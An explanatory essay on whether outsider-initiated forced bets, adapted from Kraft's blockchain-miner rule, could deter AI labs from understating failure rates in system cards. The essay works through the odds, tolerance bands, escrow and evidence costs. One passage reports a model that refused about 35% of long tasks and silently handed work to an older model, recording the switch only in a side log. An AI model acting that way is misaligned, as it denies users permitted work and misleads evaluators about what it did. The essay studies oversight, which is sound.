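# Betting against AI labs' safety claims: can open wagers deter misreporting when outsiders cannot check the results?

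## What is a forced bet against a producer, and what would one look like for an AI lab?

A forced bet is a wager that any outsider may place against a producer's published claim, and that the producer must accept at odds set by the claim. A producer is anyone who makes an output and publishes a claim about it, such as a seller of goods, a blockchain miner or a company that develops AI models. The rule is meant to make false claims expensive. A producer who understates how often its output fails is offering odds that are too generous, and anyone who notices can profit by betting against it. Daniel Kraft worked out the rule for miners, whose output everybody can see. AI labs, the companies that develop and release the most advanced models, also publish claims about their output, but outsiders can check far less of it.

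### A bet on one answer

Suppose a lab says its newest model gives a prohibited answer to 1% of the requests in a defined set. The set might hold 10,000 requests for help with things such as weapons, fraud and illegal drugs, and the lab has written down which answers count as prohibited. An outside researcher thinks the real figure is closer to 3%. Under a forced-bet rule, she can stake $100 that the model will give a prohibited answer to the next request drawn at random from the set, and the lab must take the other side even if she has persuaded no one that her estimate is right.

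The lab's 1% is the claimed rate, p. The true rate, P, is how often the model actually gives prohibited answers, which nobody may know exactly, including the lab. If the claim were right, fair odds would be 99 to 1, and the researcher would on average lose $100 ninety-nine times in a hundred and win $9,900 once. An honest lab would then only break even while carrying all the risk of a bad run, so the odds include a margin for the lab, called a house edge, ε. Kraft (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Randomness for Blockchain Games*, sets the payout per dollar staked at (1 − p)/(p + ε). With ε at 0.001, that comes to 90 instead of 99, so the researcher wins $9,000 or loses $100. On average, she loses $9 a bet if the lab's figure is accurate and gains $173 if her 3% is accurate.

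The tolerance band is the range of true rates around the claimed rate in which no bet against the producer pays. Here its upper end is just under 1.1%. If a lab's true rate is 1.05%, its published number is strictly speaking false, but no bettor has a reason to bet against it.

A $100 stake can cost the lab $9,000, and a hundred people may want to bet on the same draw. The lab therefore has to put money in escrow in advance so that winners can collect. The deposit also limits how much betting the lab can cover. For example, $1 million covers only about $11,000 of stakes on a single draw.

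Settlement is the procedure that decides who won. Someone draws the request, runs the model on it and rules whether the answer was a prohibited one. They don't have to rule on whether "1%" is true, which no single answer could show. An honest lab still loses about one bet in a hundred, so one payout doesn't show whether a lab is honest. If the claim is false, the lab loses money steadily over many bets.

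### The claims labs already publish

Labs report rates of this kind in a system card, a document they write to describe a model's safety and capability tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic states in it that its own staff ran most of the evaluations and that outside evaluators tested some versions of the model.

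Several of its figures are close to the example's 1%. Anthropic tested its models with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. On claude.ai, its consumer site, that share was 99.53% for Fable 5.1, 99.20% for Sonnet 5 and 98.54% for Opus 5, so the failure rates were 0.47%, 0.80% and 1.46%. Without the site's system prompt (the standing instructions before each conversation), Fable 5.1 failed 5.33% of the time, about eleven times as often. Both Fable 5.1 rates were measured without the real-time probes that Anthropic adds in production, so neither is exactly the rate customers experience.

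A bet would therefore have to name both the configuration and the grader. Anthropic says its grading was deliberately conservative and flagged many responses that discouraged drug use because they also contained procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have given the same answers a better score. The set of requests matters just as much. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it built its main safety benchmarks from difficult cases and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The bet would also have to specify a dated version of the claim, since OpenAI found a misconfiguration in its tests and revised that card's health-benchmark figures 19 days after publication.

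A lab might want a flattering card for two reasons. The first is that safety claims may help sell the model. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes a section on safety and alignment alongside the sales claims and the price, $8 per million input tokens. This motive may be weaker than it looks. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that customer demand is too weak a signal to motivate adequate spending on safety, and if so, safety claims win few customers. The second reason is that bad results cost money directly. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which under the company's own framework required safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI paused workloads that did not comply, an expense that a milder finding would have reduced.

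None of this shows that labs misreport. Both cards contain unwelcome results. Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", and OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. But readers doubt the numbers. Anthropic reported that one mechanism in Claude Fable 5 triggered in 0.03% of queries. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of that model's card, noted many confident claims on Twitter that the rate must have been much higher. The doubters had no money at stake in whether they were right.

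### Who may start, and who must pay

Several older arrangements also put money behind claims. They differ in who can start them and who has to take the other side.

| Arrangement | Who may start it | Who must take the other side | What a challenger can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced bet | Any outsider | The producer | The stake |
| Voluntary prediction market | Any trader | Nobody; each trade needs a willing partner | The stake |
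| Accuracy bond | The publisher, by choosing to post money | The publisher, once it has posted | At most a fee |
| Bounty | The lab, by offering a reward | The lab, on the terms it wrote | Only time and effort |
| Fine | A regulator or court | The lab | Nothing; there is no wager |

In a voluntary market, the researcher might find no one to bet with at the lab's odds, because everyone else also doubts the 1%. The price would drift towards 3% and the lab would owe nothing. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) describes a real case. Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of weather cycles, bet against the bookmaker William Hill, which took its odds from the British weather service. Over six months he won 80% of about 25 bets a month, and the bookmaker, tired of losing, adjusted its odds. The weather service refused to make even token bets with him, but under a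 forced bet it would have had to pay his winnings.

An accuracy bond fails because a lab that knows its rate is 3% can decline to post one. A bounty for prohibited answers does not test the rate. A lab that claims 1% has already admitted that such answers exist, so a finder can produce one and collect the reward without contradicting the claim. A fine requires an authority with enough proof to impose it, so an outsider who has good grounds for doubt but no proof has no role.

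### From scientific wagers to compulsory bets

Hanson, then an AI researcher and later an economist, wanted scientists to stake money on disputed claims because, he argued, academic life rewards popularity over being right. He traced the idea to a challenge made in about 1651 by chemical physicians who were shut out of the British medical schools. They offered to divide 200 or 500 patients by lot between themselves and the established doctors and count the funerals. Each side would deposit 300 florins, and the side with fewer funerals would take the money. In Hanson's modern version, a bank holds the stakes, a judging organisation agrees in advance to rule on the question, and traders on both sides voluntarily buy and sell claims on the outcome until it rules.

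Hanson later applied the idea to the press. In *News Accuracy Bonds* he proposed that publishers post money payable to anyone who shows an article to be false, with a larger bond signalling more confidence. Independent organisations would judge the challenges, and the money would be held in escrow or otherwise guaranteed. A challenger would pay the judging fee up front and get back double if the challenge succeeded. A publisher could limit its losses, for instance by paying at most two bonds on any one day's news. Hanson also asked why publishers don't already do this. He suggested that bonds would remind readers how often papers err (a 2007 study found some error in 59% of articles), or that readers don't care much about accuracy.

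Hanson later noted in *News Error Markets* that news sources could have posted such bonds for centuries, but few ever had. Under his new design, which did not depend on sources posting bonds, anyone could pay to open a market on whether a particular kind of judge would find a given statement wrong. The text would turn pink on the reader's screen if the market price implied more than a 5% chance of error, and red above 25%. A levy on the bettors' holdings would pay the judge. If the pool was too small for that, the market would enter the whole pool in a lottery. In an example from Hanson's 1990 paper, two people have $10 at stake, no more than 10% of it may go on judging, and the judge wants $5. The whole $10 goes into a lottery that turns it into $50 or nothing, and the judge has work to do only if it wins. An author whose statement turned out false would lose money only if he had chosen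 to trade.

*Truth Bounties*, by the law professors Arbel and Gilbert (2024), gives the most detailed version of the voluntary bond. Despite the name, the scheme is a bond because the speaker chooses to put up the money. Gilbert explained the steps on the podcast Taboo Trades. A journalist deposits a sum in escrow when a story appears, and an icon beside the story shows readers that the deposit exists. Anyone can file a challenge, which goes to private arbitrators. If they find the story inaccurate or misleading, the challenger takes the deposit. If not, the deposit stays in escrow and others may still challenge the story. If only one challenge were allowed, a dishonest author could have a friend bring a hopeless case first to block later ones. To keep out frivolous cases, Arbel and Gilbert suggest a time limit of, for example, one year, and a fee, which Harper and Bambauer (2026), in *100%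 Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)*, quote as a single-digit percentage of the bounty.

Their precedent is an advertisement for a patent medicine, the Carbolic Smoke Ball. Its makers promised £100 to any user who still caught influenza and backed the promise with £1,000 in a bank, according to UVA Law, Gilbert's law school. Gilbert expects liars to stay out of the system, and thinks a missing icon would therefore serve as a warning to readers. That works only if most honest speakers have joined, so readers can infer almost nothing from a missing icon while few people use the system.

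Hanson's error markets let an outsider start the bet, but the author is free to ignore the result. Truth bounties make the author pay, but only if he has volunteered. Kraft's rule applies to miners, who can skew a blockchain game's random events by discarding blocks they dislike. It lets an outsider start the bet and obliges the producer, here the miner, to pay.

Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule for AI labs, so it has to be adapted from a quite different setting. The nearest AI proposals each contain one half of it or the other, and none would let an outsider who merely doubts a published figure of 1% bet against that figure. In *Extinction Bounties*, a lab that trains too powerful a model pays an enormous fine, which goes to the first person to expose the violation. *Safety Standards* would have a regulator pay auditors for eliciting a dangerous capability, which means getting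 a model to show the most it can do in a test. AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance because insurers have money at stake, whereas verifiers hired by labs do not, but an insurer pays only for harm that has already happened.

### Evidence for betting and evidence for settling

The researcher needs evidence twice, first to decide whether the bet is worth making. She might send 500 requests from the set to the public version of the model and get 15 prohibited answers, when the lab's claim implies about five. She might also have heard something from a former employee or noticed that an earlier card was too optimistic. She can use all of this evidence, even if it is incomplete, because she only has to convince herself and loses her own money if she is wrong.

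To settle the bet against a lab that stands to lose $9,000, the evidence has to come from the right model, in the configuration the claim describes, under the agreed grading standard. Her 15 answers may count for little by that test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent evaluators ran Claude Fable 5 on long tasks, the system refused about 35% of them and switched midway to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, noting the change in a separate log event and not in the response. A tester who overlooked the log would have credited one model with another's work. Better evaluation access (the right version, permission, tools, internal records and enough queries) would help. But as *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* points out, outsiders have no independent way to confirm that the system an inspector examined is the one the lab released, and more queries cannot fix this, so the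 lab can always reply that she tested something else.

For Kraft's miners, both uses rely on the same public record. Anyone can count past blocks to see whether a miner's results are skewed in one direction, and the next block settles the bet by a fixed rule, without a judge or the miner's help.

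## Why does the bet stop a producer from skewing its output?

A blockchain miner can skew a random event because he sees the outcome before anyone else does. Programs on a blockchain cannot generate random numbers on their own, since every computer on the network has to reach the same result from the same data, so many of them take their random numbers from the blocks. A game might open a treasure chest whenever the next block's hash, a long number calculated from the block's contents, is even. The miner who assembles that block can calculate the hash in private and, if it is odd, discard the block and make another. Hacking Distributed's *how not to run a blockchain lottery* (2017) describes this trick in its analysis of one lottery's code and reports the same underlying design in at least a dozen faulty applications.

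Discarding a block costs the miner the reward for publishing it. Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness*, credit Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder with working out how much a Bitcoin miner loses by biasing the output this way. The lost reward deters the miner only when the prize is small. Kraft wanted a method that would work for massive game worlds with valuable prizes, because the safer methods he knew of suited only games between a few players. His rule still lets miners discard blocks, but other people can make money when a miner does so too often.

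### When a bet pays

Let D be the event, here the opening of the chest, and let p be its natural probability, meaning its probability if the miner publishes every block he finds. The miner gains R_w if D happens, perhaps because his character is standing next to the chest. Forcing D costs him C_d on average.

Suppose the chest opens half the time (p = 0.5), R_w is $100 and C_d is $10. The $10 is what he spends on average each time he sets out to force D, including the half of cases where the chest opens by itself and he spends nothing. When he does have to discard blocks, he spends $20 on average, which is C_d/(1 − p). Without betting, he earns an average of $50 if he publishes whatever comes up and $90 if he forces D. He therefore forces D every time, and the chest always opens instead of opening half the time.

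Anyone can bet on D at Kraft's odds, which pay β = (1 − p)/(p + ε) per dollar if D happens. Kraft calls β the winning factor. If p is 0.5 and the house edge ε is 0.01, β is about 98 cents.

If D really happens at rate P, a bettor wins β with probability P and loses her dollar with probability 1 − P. The bet pays when Pβ is greater than 1 − P, or in other words when P is above 1/(1 + β). Putting in the formula for β gives the condition

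P > (p + ε)/(1 + ε).

In the example the threshold is 0.51/1.01, or 50.495%. She can also bet that D will not happen, at odds based on 1 − p instead of p, and that bet pays only if P is below p/(1 + ε), which is 49.505%. The tolerance band between these two figures is ε/(1 + ε) wide whatever p is, or about one percentage point here. That is small compared with a coin flip's 50%, but about ten times the probability of an event that should happen once in a thousand blocks.

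The house edge earns an honest miner (1 − p)ε/(p + ε) on average for each dollar staked on D, or about one cent.

### What the bets do to the miner

Now suppose bettors have staked b dollars on D in total, and the miner has just found a block in which D does not happen. If he publishes it, he keeps the b dollars. If he discards blocks until D happens, he gains R_w, but he gives up those b dollars, pays the bettors βb and spends C_d/(1 − p) on average. Cheating is worth his while only if

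R_w − C_d/(1 − p) > b(β + 1).

Each dollar staked costs a cheating miner $1.98, because he loses the dollar he would have won and also has to pay out 98 cents. In the example, his temptation (the left-hand side) is $80, so bets of about $40.40 are enough to cancel it.

The table shows his average earnings at different levels of betting, assuming that forcing the chest to stay shut also costs $10 on average.

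| Total staked on D | Miner publishes every block | Miner forces D | Miner forces the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50.00 | $90.00 | −$10.00 |
| $20 | $50.20 | $70.40 | $10.00 |
| $40.40 | $50.40 | $50.40 | $30.40 |
| $50 | $50.50 | $41.00 | $40.00 |
| $80 | $50.80 | $11.60 | $70.00 |

### Three equilibria

Kraft finds three kinds of equilibrium, which are combinations of strategies where neither the miner nor the bettors could gain by changing strategy alone. Which kind applies depends on the size of the prize and on the cap, the largest total of bets that the miner has to accept.

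If the prize is smaller than C_d/(1 − p), which is $20 here, cheating costs more than it earns. The miner stays honest without any bets, and nobody has a reason to place one.

Asphodel's Prologue, a live game on the Ethereum blockchain, depends on this case. It uses a block's random number to set the traits of a creature the player receives. Ethereum has replaced miners with validators, who put up a deposit and take turns producing blocks, and they can still withhold a block whose random number they dislike. *Native Randomness Sourcing with Looser Guarantees*, a post about the game's design, estimates that a validator who withheld a block in July 2026 gave up about 0.05 ETH, Ethereum's currency. A player could buy a fresh draw of the traits in the game for about 0.0037 ETH, so withholding a block would cost more than thirteen times as much.

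The protection weakens if one party controls several blocks in a row, because each extra block doubles the number of results to choose from but adds only one lost reward to the cost. At the post's prices, six blocks in a row would give the party 64 possible results, worth about 0.24 ETH, for about 0.15 ETH in lost rewards, though the post gives seven as the number at which skewing becomes profitable. By the post's calculation, a party with 10% of all validators would wait about 12 years for a run of six.

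The bet fails to deter the miner when the prize is large and the cap is low. With a cap of $20, he earns $70.40 by forcing D and $50.20 by staying honest, so he forces D every time and the chest always opens. The bettors stake the full $20 and collect $19.60 at every event, which takes a share of the miner's gain but doesn't stop him.

Once the cap is above $40.40, the miner can neither always cheat nor always stay honest in equilibrium. If he always cheated, bettors would raise their stakes until cheating left him worse off. If he never cheated, bettors would lose money on average and leave, and he could then gain $80 by cheating. He therefore cheats just often enough for bettors to break even. If he forces D with probability q and otherwise publishes whatever comes up, D happens at rate q + (1 − q)p. Setting this equal to the bettors' threshold gives q = ε/(1 + ε), or about one event in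 101. The bettors stake $40.40 in total, so he earns $50.40 whether he cheats or not. Without them he would have earned $90.

The $40.40 stake makes more sense as a level to which betting returns than as an amount bettors choose, because a bettor who only breaks even has no reason to prefer it to $30. If stakes fall below that level, the miner cheats more, bets become profitable and bettors come back. If stakes rise above it, he stops cheating and bettors lose about a cent on the dollar until some leave.

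Kraft's Theorem 15 turns this into a guarantee. Let b now stand for the cap. If

b(β + 1) > R_w − C_d/(1 − p),

then in equilibrium D happens with probability at most (p + ε)/(1 + ε). In the example the cap has to exceed about $40.40, and the chest then opens at most 50.5% of the time, against 100% with no betting. Kraft describes the remaining skew as slightly more than 0.5%, though his formula gives 0.495 percentage points.

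That limit depends only on ε, not on the size of the prize. If the chest held $1,000, the cap would have to be about $495, but the chest would still open no more than 50.5% of the time. Cutting ε to 0.001 would lower the limit to 50.05%, but the honest miner would then earn only a tenth of a cent per dollar staked while keeping just as much money tied up to cover the bets.

### Too much betting

The last row of the table shows a danger that Kraft also analyses. If bettors stake $80 on D, the miner does best by preventing D. He loses the $100 prize but collects $80 from the bettors every time, less the $10 it costs him to prevent D.

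Suppose the miner finds a block in which D happens. Publishing it brings him R_w and costs him βb. If he discards blocks until D fails, he gets b instead and pays the cost of the discarded blocks, which averages $20 when he has to discard any. Forcing D to fail is profitable when b(β + 1) is greater than R_w plus that cost, which in the example means bets above about $60.60. For bets between $40.40 and $60.60, he does best by publishing honestly.

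In equilibrium nobody stakes that much, because any bet on D beyond $60.60 would be certain to lose. But a crowd might. If ten people each knew about the $100 prize and staked $10 on D without checking the others' bets, they would create a bias in the opposite direction to the one they hoped to profit from. Someone quicker could then bet on the opposite outcome and win. A designer who knew the prize could prevent this by setting the cap at, for example, $50, which is high enough for Theorem 15 to apply but too low for the reversal to occur.

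### What the proof takes for granted

The game's code fixes p, and nobody disputes that half of all hashes are even. A miner cheats by pushing the actual rate P away from p, whereas a lab misreports by publishing a p that is lower than its model's actual failure rate P. The bettor's threshold is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the two rates. The producer's calculation differs, because a miner can cheat at one event in 101 and stay honest at the rest, while a lab publishes one number and has to stand by it for every draw. The lab also gains from the claim rather than from the event, so Kraft's condition for the cap would need a new left-hand side.

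The outcome also has to be public, and the program has to be able to pay the winner automatically. Hashes are unusually good for this. Other public numbers can cause trouble, as Onofri and colleagues show with the 2009 municipal election in Takoma Park. An audit of the results used financial data, and the independent auditor obtained slightly different prices. If people had bet on those prices, someone would have had to decide which set counted, a problem that never arises with a hash.

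Bettors need to know roughly how often the miner cheats, and a blockchain's past record is public and free to check. *Forking the RANDAO* (Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, 2025) made the kind of check a bettor would want. Ethereum uses its random numbers to choose which validators will produce later blocks. Each block earns money, so a large staking company could gain by withholding a block at the right moment. The paper compared the number of blocks that big stakers received over two years, to October 2024, with the number an unbiased lottery would have given them. In 46,879 draws, Lido, the largest staker, had published every block it could have withheld, and the results fitted the unbiased lottery well. Lido had missed at least one such block before another 80 draws. It received 746 blocks from those draws, when chance alone would have given it about 752.

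Nagy and colleagues could also count the opportunities Lido let pass, because its published blocks revealed what each alternative would have produced. In 12,883 of the draws, Lido would have received more blocks by withholding something. Including other forms of manipulation, they estimate that it gave up 74,782 blocks in total, and they call this behaviour economically irrational. Kraft's miner, who cares only about profit, would have cheated. Lido may have worried about its reputation, or it may have had trouble coordinating the many separate operators who run its validators. The model seems to overestimate how readily large producers cheat, at least when everybody can inspect the record afterwards.

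The miner also needs at least $39.60 in escrow to cover bets of $40.40. Miners choose which transactions go into their blocks, so the bets must reach the chain without his consent. If he could leave out every bet against him, he would earn $90, the same as if there were no betting.

Kraft's theorem covers one event at a time, but a single block may decide hundreds. Suppose it decides two chests, each with an even chance of opening, and the miner gains only if both open. He can discard every block in which exactly one of them opens and publish the rest. Each chest still opens half the time, so no bet on either chest alone makes money. But both now open together 50% of the time instead of 25%. Bettors could catch him only by betting on the pair, and hundreds of events have far too many combinations for anyone to watch them all.

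Combinations can matter a good deal in practice. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, calculated the best strategy for a validator that holds 35% of the money deposited on Ethereum. If every block is worth the same, manipulation raises its income from 35 units per 100 blocks to about 37. They then added a bonus worth ten blocks for any run of five or more, a made-up figure to represent the profit from manipulating prices across several blocks. With the bonus, honest behaviour earned 44 units and manipulation about 50, so the gain from manipulation rose from under 6% to roughly 14%.

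The weakest assumption looks to be that bettors know R_w. They need it to judge how much to stake, but a miner has a strong incentive to hide it. He could own the character beside the chest under another name, or someone else could pay him to open the chest. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) presents PayToBias, a working program that runs such payments as an auction on Ethereum. When a validator is due to produce the last blocks before a draw, he reveals the random numbers he would contribute. Other people work out which blocks they want him to publish or withhold, and bid for that pattern. He carries out the pattern that attracted the most money, and the program checks the chain's record and pays him. Validators don't forfeit their deposit for withholding a block, so he risks only the lost rewards.

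In the chest example, a $50 bribe would raise the stakes needed from $40.40 to about $65.60. If the bettors didn't know about the bribe and still staked $40.40, the miner would cheat every time, until they noticed from the record that the chest was opening too often. A bettor couldn't gain by paying the bribe herself to make her own bet win, because the miner would lose as much on the bet as she won. The money has to come from someone with another interest in the outcome, and that interest could be large. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, warn that staking companies might join forces temporarily if they could foresee an especially lucrative block.

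### What blockchains do instead

Kraft described his betting system as still to be built, and nobody appears to have built it since. Ethereum's design allows a small bias in its random numbers. It divides time into rounds of 32 places, each for one block, and keeps a running random number called RANDAO. A validator cannot choose what its block contributes to this number, but it can withhold the contribution by withholding the block. A validator that holds the last k places in a round can therefore choose among 2^k results, two for a single place and eight for three. Alpturer and colleagues calculate that a validator with 20% of the deposits can end up with 20.68% of the blocks by withholding blocks optimally. Nagy and colleagues found a more harmful strategy, in which the validator also builds in secret on an older block and gets the network to drop an honest rival's block. This raises the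 share to 20.96%, and for a validator with 30% of the deposits, it raises the share from 31.45% to 32.84%.

Application builders can add their own protection. In the player duels of Asphodel's Prologue, the matchmaking service commits to a secret number in advance, and the program combines that number with Ethereum's. A validator who doesn't know the secret number cannot tell whether withholding a block would help.

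More thorough remedies prevent every validator from seeing the result early. One is to produce the random number with a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a fixed minimum time even on fast hardware and whose answer others can check. A validator would then have to publish or withhold his block before he could know the effect. Nagy and colleagues think this would solve the problem, but note that it has severe hardware requirements. They also consider having validators generate the number jointly, so that no single validator can spoil it, but the only known suitable scheme does not work with as many validators as Ethereum has. Longer rounds would reduce the bias without removing it. Some people in the Ethereum community would rather punish manipulators by common agreement, which Nagy and colleagues think would be hard to reach and enforce.

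Randomness can also come from outside the blockchain. Onofri and colleagues propose taking it from changes in cryptocurrency prices. Using trades in eleven currencies on the Binance exchange, they found that every five-minute period of 2025 contained enough unpredictable movement by their measure. Their method still needs a delay function, because a trader who could calculate the result in time could change it with a few trades.

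The proposal most like Kraft's is a fine. Alpturer and colleagues examined a penalty for missing any of the last eight places in a round, with larger fines for later places and for several misses together. Missing only the final place would cost 1.125 times a base amount, and missing all eight would cost nine times the base. For validators with 5% to 10% of the deposits, they calculated how large the base amount must be for honesty to come within a small margin of the best strategy. Like Kraft's cap, the base amount has to grow with what the validator stands to gain.

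Such a fine needs no bettors, but honest validators would sometimes pay it, because small operators miss 1% to 2% of their places by accident. Kraft's honest miner also loses some bets, but on average he makes a profit. The fine also works only if everyone can see that a validator missed his place. When a miner throws away a block, nobody else knows he found one, so nobody can fine him. A bettor can still win money from him, because she only has to be right about how often the chest opens and doesn't have to prove that he discarded anything.

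## How large a false claim survives when failures are rare and evidence is expensive?

Even a bettor who doesn't have to prove wrongdoing profits only if the true failure rate exceeds the claimed one by enough to cover the house edge and the cost of estimating the true rate. A house edge of 0.01 left the miner almost no room to skew the treasure chest, but AI labs claim failure rates of 1% or less, and the same edge leaves them a great deal of room to understate rates that low.

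### A fixed edge and a small rate

Kraft's threshold for a profitable bet is (p + ε)/(1 + ε). He wrote about games, and the examples here apply his formula to AI. With ε at 0.01, a claimed failure rate of 1% has a threshold of 0.02/1.01, or 1.98%, so the true rate can be almost twice the claim before a bet is profitable. A claim of 0.01% has a threshold of 1%, a hundred times the claim. A lab could even claim that its model never fails, and a bet against it would not be profitable if the true rate was 0.99% or lower.

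Kraft noticed that betting works least well for rare events. He measured the skew in percentage points, which makes it only about twice as large for a rare event as for a coin flip, but someone reading a system card is more likely to care about the ratio. Anthropic claimed a rate of 0.47% for Claude Fable 5.1. With an edge of 0.01, a bettor who knew the true rate would only break even against that claim if the true rate were 1.46%, about three times as high. Anthropic reported 1.46% for Opus 5, so it could have published Fable's figure for Opus without giving that bettor a profit.

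The obvious fix is to make the edge proportional to the claim. If ε is a tenth of p, the threshold is about 1.1 times the claim for any small rate. The table compares the two rules and shows what the fix costs an honest lab that can lose at most $1 million on each draw.

| Claimed rate | Threshold with ε = 0.01 | Threshold with ε = 0.1p | Payout on a $100 stake with ε = 0.1p | Honest lab's average profit per draw with ε = 0.1p |
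|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.9% | $818 | $10,000 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 1.10% | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.11% | $90,800 | $100 |
| 0.01% | 1.00% | 0.011% | $909,000 | $10 |

An honest lab's average profit on a draw is ε times the most it might have to pay. With a fixed edge of 0.01 and $1 million at risk, that is $10,000 whatever the claim. With the proportional edge, a lab that truthfully claims 0.01% earns an average of $10 per draw. Over 10,000 fully backed draws, it would collect about $1.1 million in stakes and pay out $1 million once on average. But it would have a 26% chance of paying at least twice and so losing about $900,000 or more overall. Few labs would take that risk voluntarily, and a rule requiring them to would most burden those whose models rarely fail.

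### Long odds need a large deposit

The payout per dollar staked is roughly one divided by the claimed rate, so a modest bet against a very small rate can ruin the lab. If the claimed rate is one in a million, a $100 stake could win about $91 million. Kraft saw a milder version of this problem, in which a miner's losses could exceed the reward for a block. He therefore expected miners to deposit a large sum before they could produce blocks, and he admitted that this would change the system significantly.

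If the lab's deposit stays at $1 million, the stakes have to shrink instead. With the proportional edge, a claim of 0.01% allows only $110 of stakes on one draw, about a hundredth of what a claim of 1% allows. The penalty for lying shrinks too. A lab that claims 1% when the true rate is 3% loses about $19,200 per fully backed draw on average, while a lab that claims 0.01% when the true rate is 0.03% loses about $190, although both understate their rates by a factor of three. The second lab would need roughly $100 million in escrow to face the same average loss as the first.

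### The cost of finding out

So far the bettor has known the true rate for free. Now suppose she spends k on evidence for a single bet of size b. Her winnings have to cover k as well as the stakes she loses, and the threshold becomes

P > (1 + k/b)(p + ε)/(1 + ε).

Let p and ε both be 0.01, and let the lab pay out at most $1 million on a draw. The odds are 49.5 to 1, so the bettor can stake about $20,200. If the evidence costs $50,000, perhaps because experts have to grade the answers, the true failure rate at which she breaks even rises from 1.98% to about 6.9%. The lab could therefore understate its failure rate almost sevenfold without giving anyone a financial reason to check.

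Nearly all of that increase comes from the ratio of the evidence cost to the maximum payout, which is 5% here. The cost adds about five percentage points to the threshold whatever rate the lab claims, so narrowing the edge hardly lowers it. A lab that claimed a rate of 0.01% would be safe from challenge even if its true rate were just over 5%, about 500 times its claim.

Even the 6.9% figure is optimistic for the bettor, because it assumes that her $50,000 investigation will find a false claim. If only one investigation in four does, each successful bet has to pay for four investigations, and the figure rises to about 21.6%.

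She can lower the threshold by using the same evidence for many bets. It falls to about 2.5% over ten draws and 2.03% over a hundred, provided the lab refills its escrow whenever she wins. Against a claim of 0.01%, with the proportional edge, she would need about 500 bets of $110 to lower it to 0.021%. She would also need to be rich enough to risk losing the roughly $105,000 she spends on stakes and evidence. If the true rate is 0.1%, ten times the claim, she makes $395,000 on average, but three times out of five she wins nothing.

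A better remedy is to bet on a batch of answers, which Kraft's formula allows. If a claimed failure rate of 0.01% is accurate, 10,000 random requests will produce four or more prohibited answers about 1.9% of the time. If the bet is on that event, and the fixed edge of 0.01, the $1 million limit and the $50,000 cost stay the same, an outsider betting against the claim can stake about $29,500. She profits on average once the event's probability passes 7.7%, which happens at a true failure rate of about 0.016%. The largest false claim that survives then understates the failure rate by a factor of 1.6 instead of 500, and an honest lab still earns an average of $10,000 per batch.

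The hard part then becomes settling the bet, because someone has to run and grade 10,000 answers for each one, and the grading has to be extremely accurate. A grader who wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand would produce ten false alarms in a batch where an honest lab expects one real failure.

### Evidence measured as winnings

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) sets out Glenn Shafer's method of testing by betting, which gives a convenient way to work out how many answers the bettor needs to see before she can trust her own estimate. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. The factor by which her money has grown is called an e-value. If she has turned $1 into $20, she has good reason to doubt the hypothesis, because a fair game seldom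 multiplies anyone's money by twenty.

Suppose the lab claims that 1% of answers are prohibited and she suspects 2%. She can arrange her bets so that her money doubles after each prohibited answer and falls by about 1% (a factor of 0.98/0.99) after each acceptable one. If the lab is right, each bet multiplies her money on average by 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bets are fair.

Suppose she stops as soon as she has $20. In a fair game she cannot average more than $1 when she stops, and her balance can never fall below zero. If she reached $20 more than one time in 20, those cases alone would push the average above $1. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/20, a result called Ville's inequality. It holds however long she plays and whatever she decides along the way. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*,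 contrast this with the ordinary p-value, which measures how surprising the results would be if the hypothesis were true. A tester who checks a p-value after every result and stops when it is low enough will eventually reject even a true hypothesis.

If the true rate really is P, and she bets on P, the logarithm of her money grows on average by

P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p))

per answer. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For 2% against 1% it is about 0.0039. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so she needs roughly 3/0.0039, or 765 answers. The general rule, as Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) report in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, is to divide the logarithm of the target wealth by the growth rate. It becomes exact only for very demanding targets,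 so the numbers below are rough guides.

| Claimed rate | True rate | Answers needed for 20-fold wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 765 |
| 1% | 3% | 228 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 77,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2,100 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 83 |

If the ratio of the true failure rate to the claimed rate stays the same, exposing a false claim takes about a hundred times as many answers when the rates are a hundred times smaller. The researcher who got 15 prohibited answers from 500 requests had well over the evidence she needed. If she had bet on 3% from the start, her dollar would have grown to about $720. In the last row, a claim that is too low by a factor of a hundred takes only about 83 answers to expose, yet nobody could profit from exposing it through the forced bet with a fixed edge of 0.01.

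A bettor's money grows more slowly with real bets than with imaginary ones because the real odds include the house edge. If the claimed failure rate is 1%, the true rate is 2% and the edge is 0.001, her money grows fastest when she stakes about 0.9% of it on each draw. She would then need about 1,000 draws to multiply it by 20, compared with 765 at fair odds.

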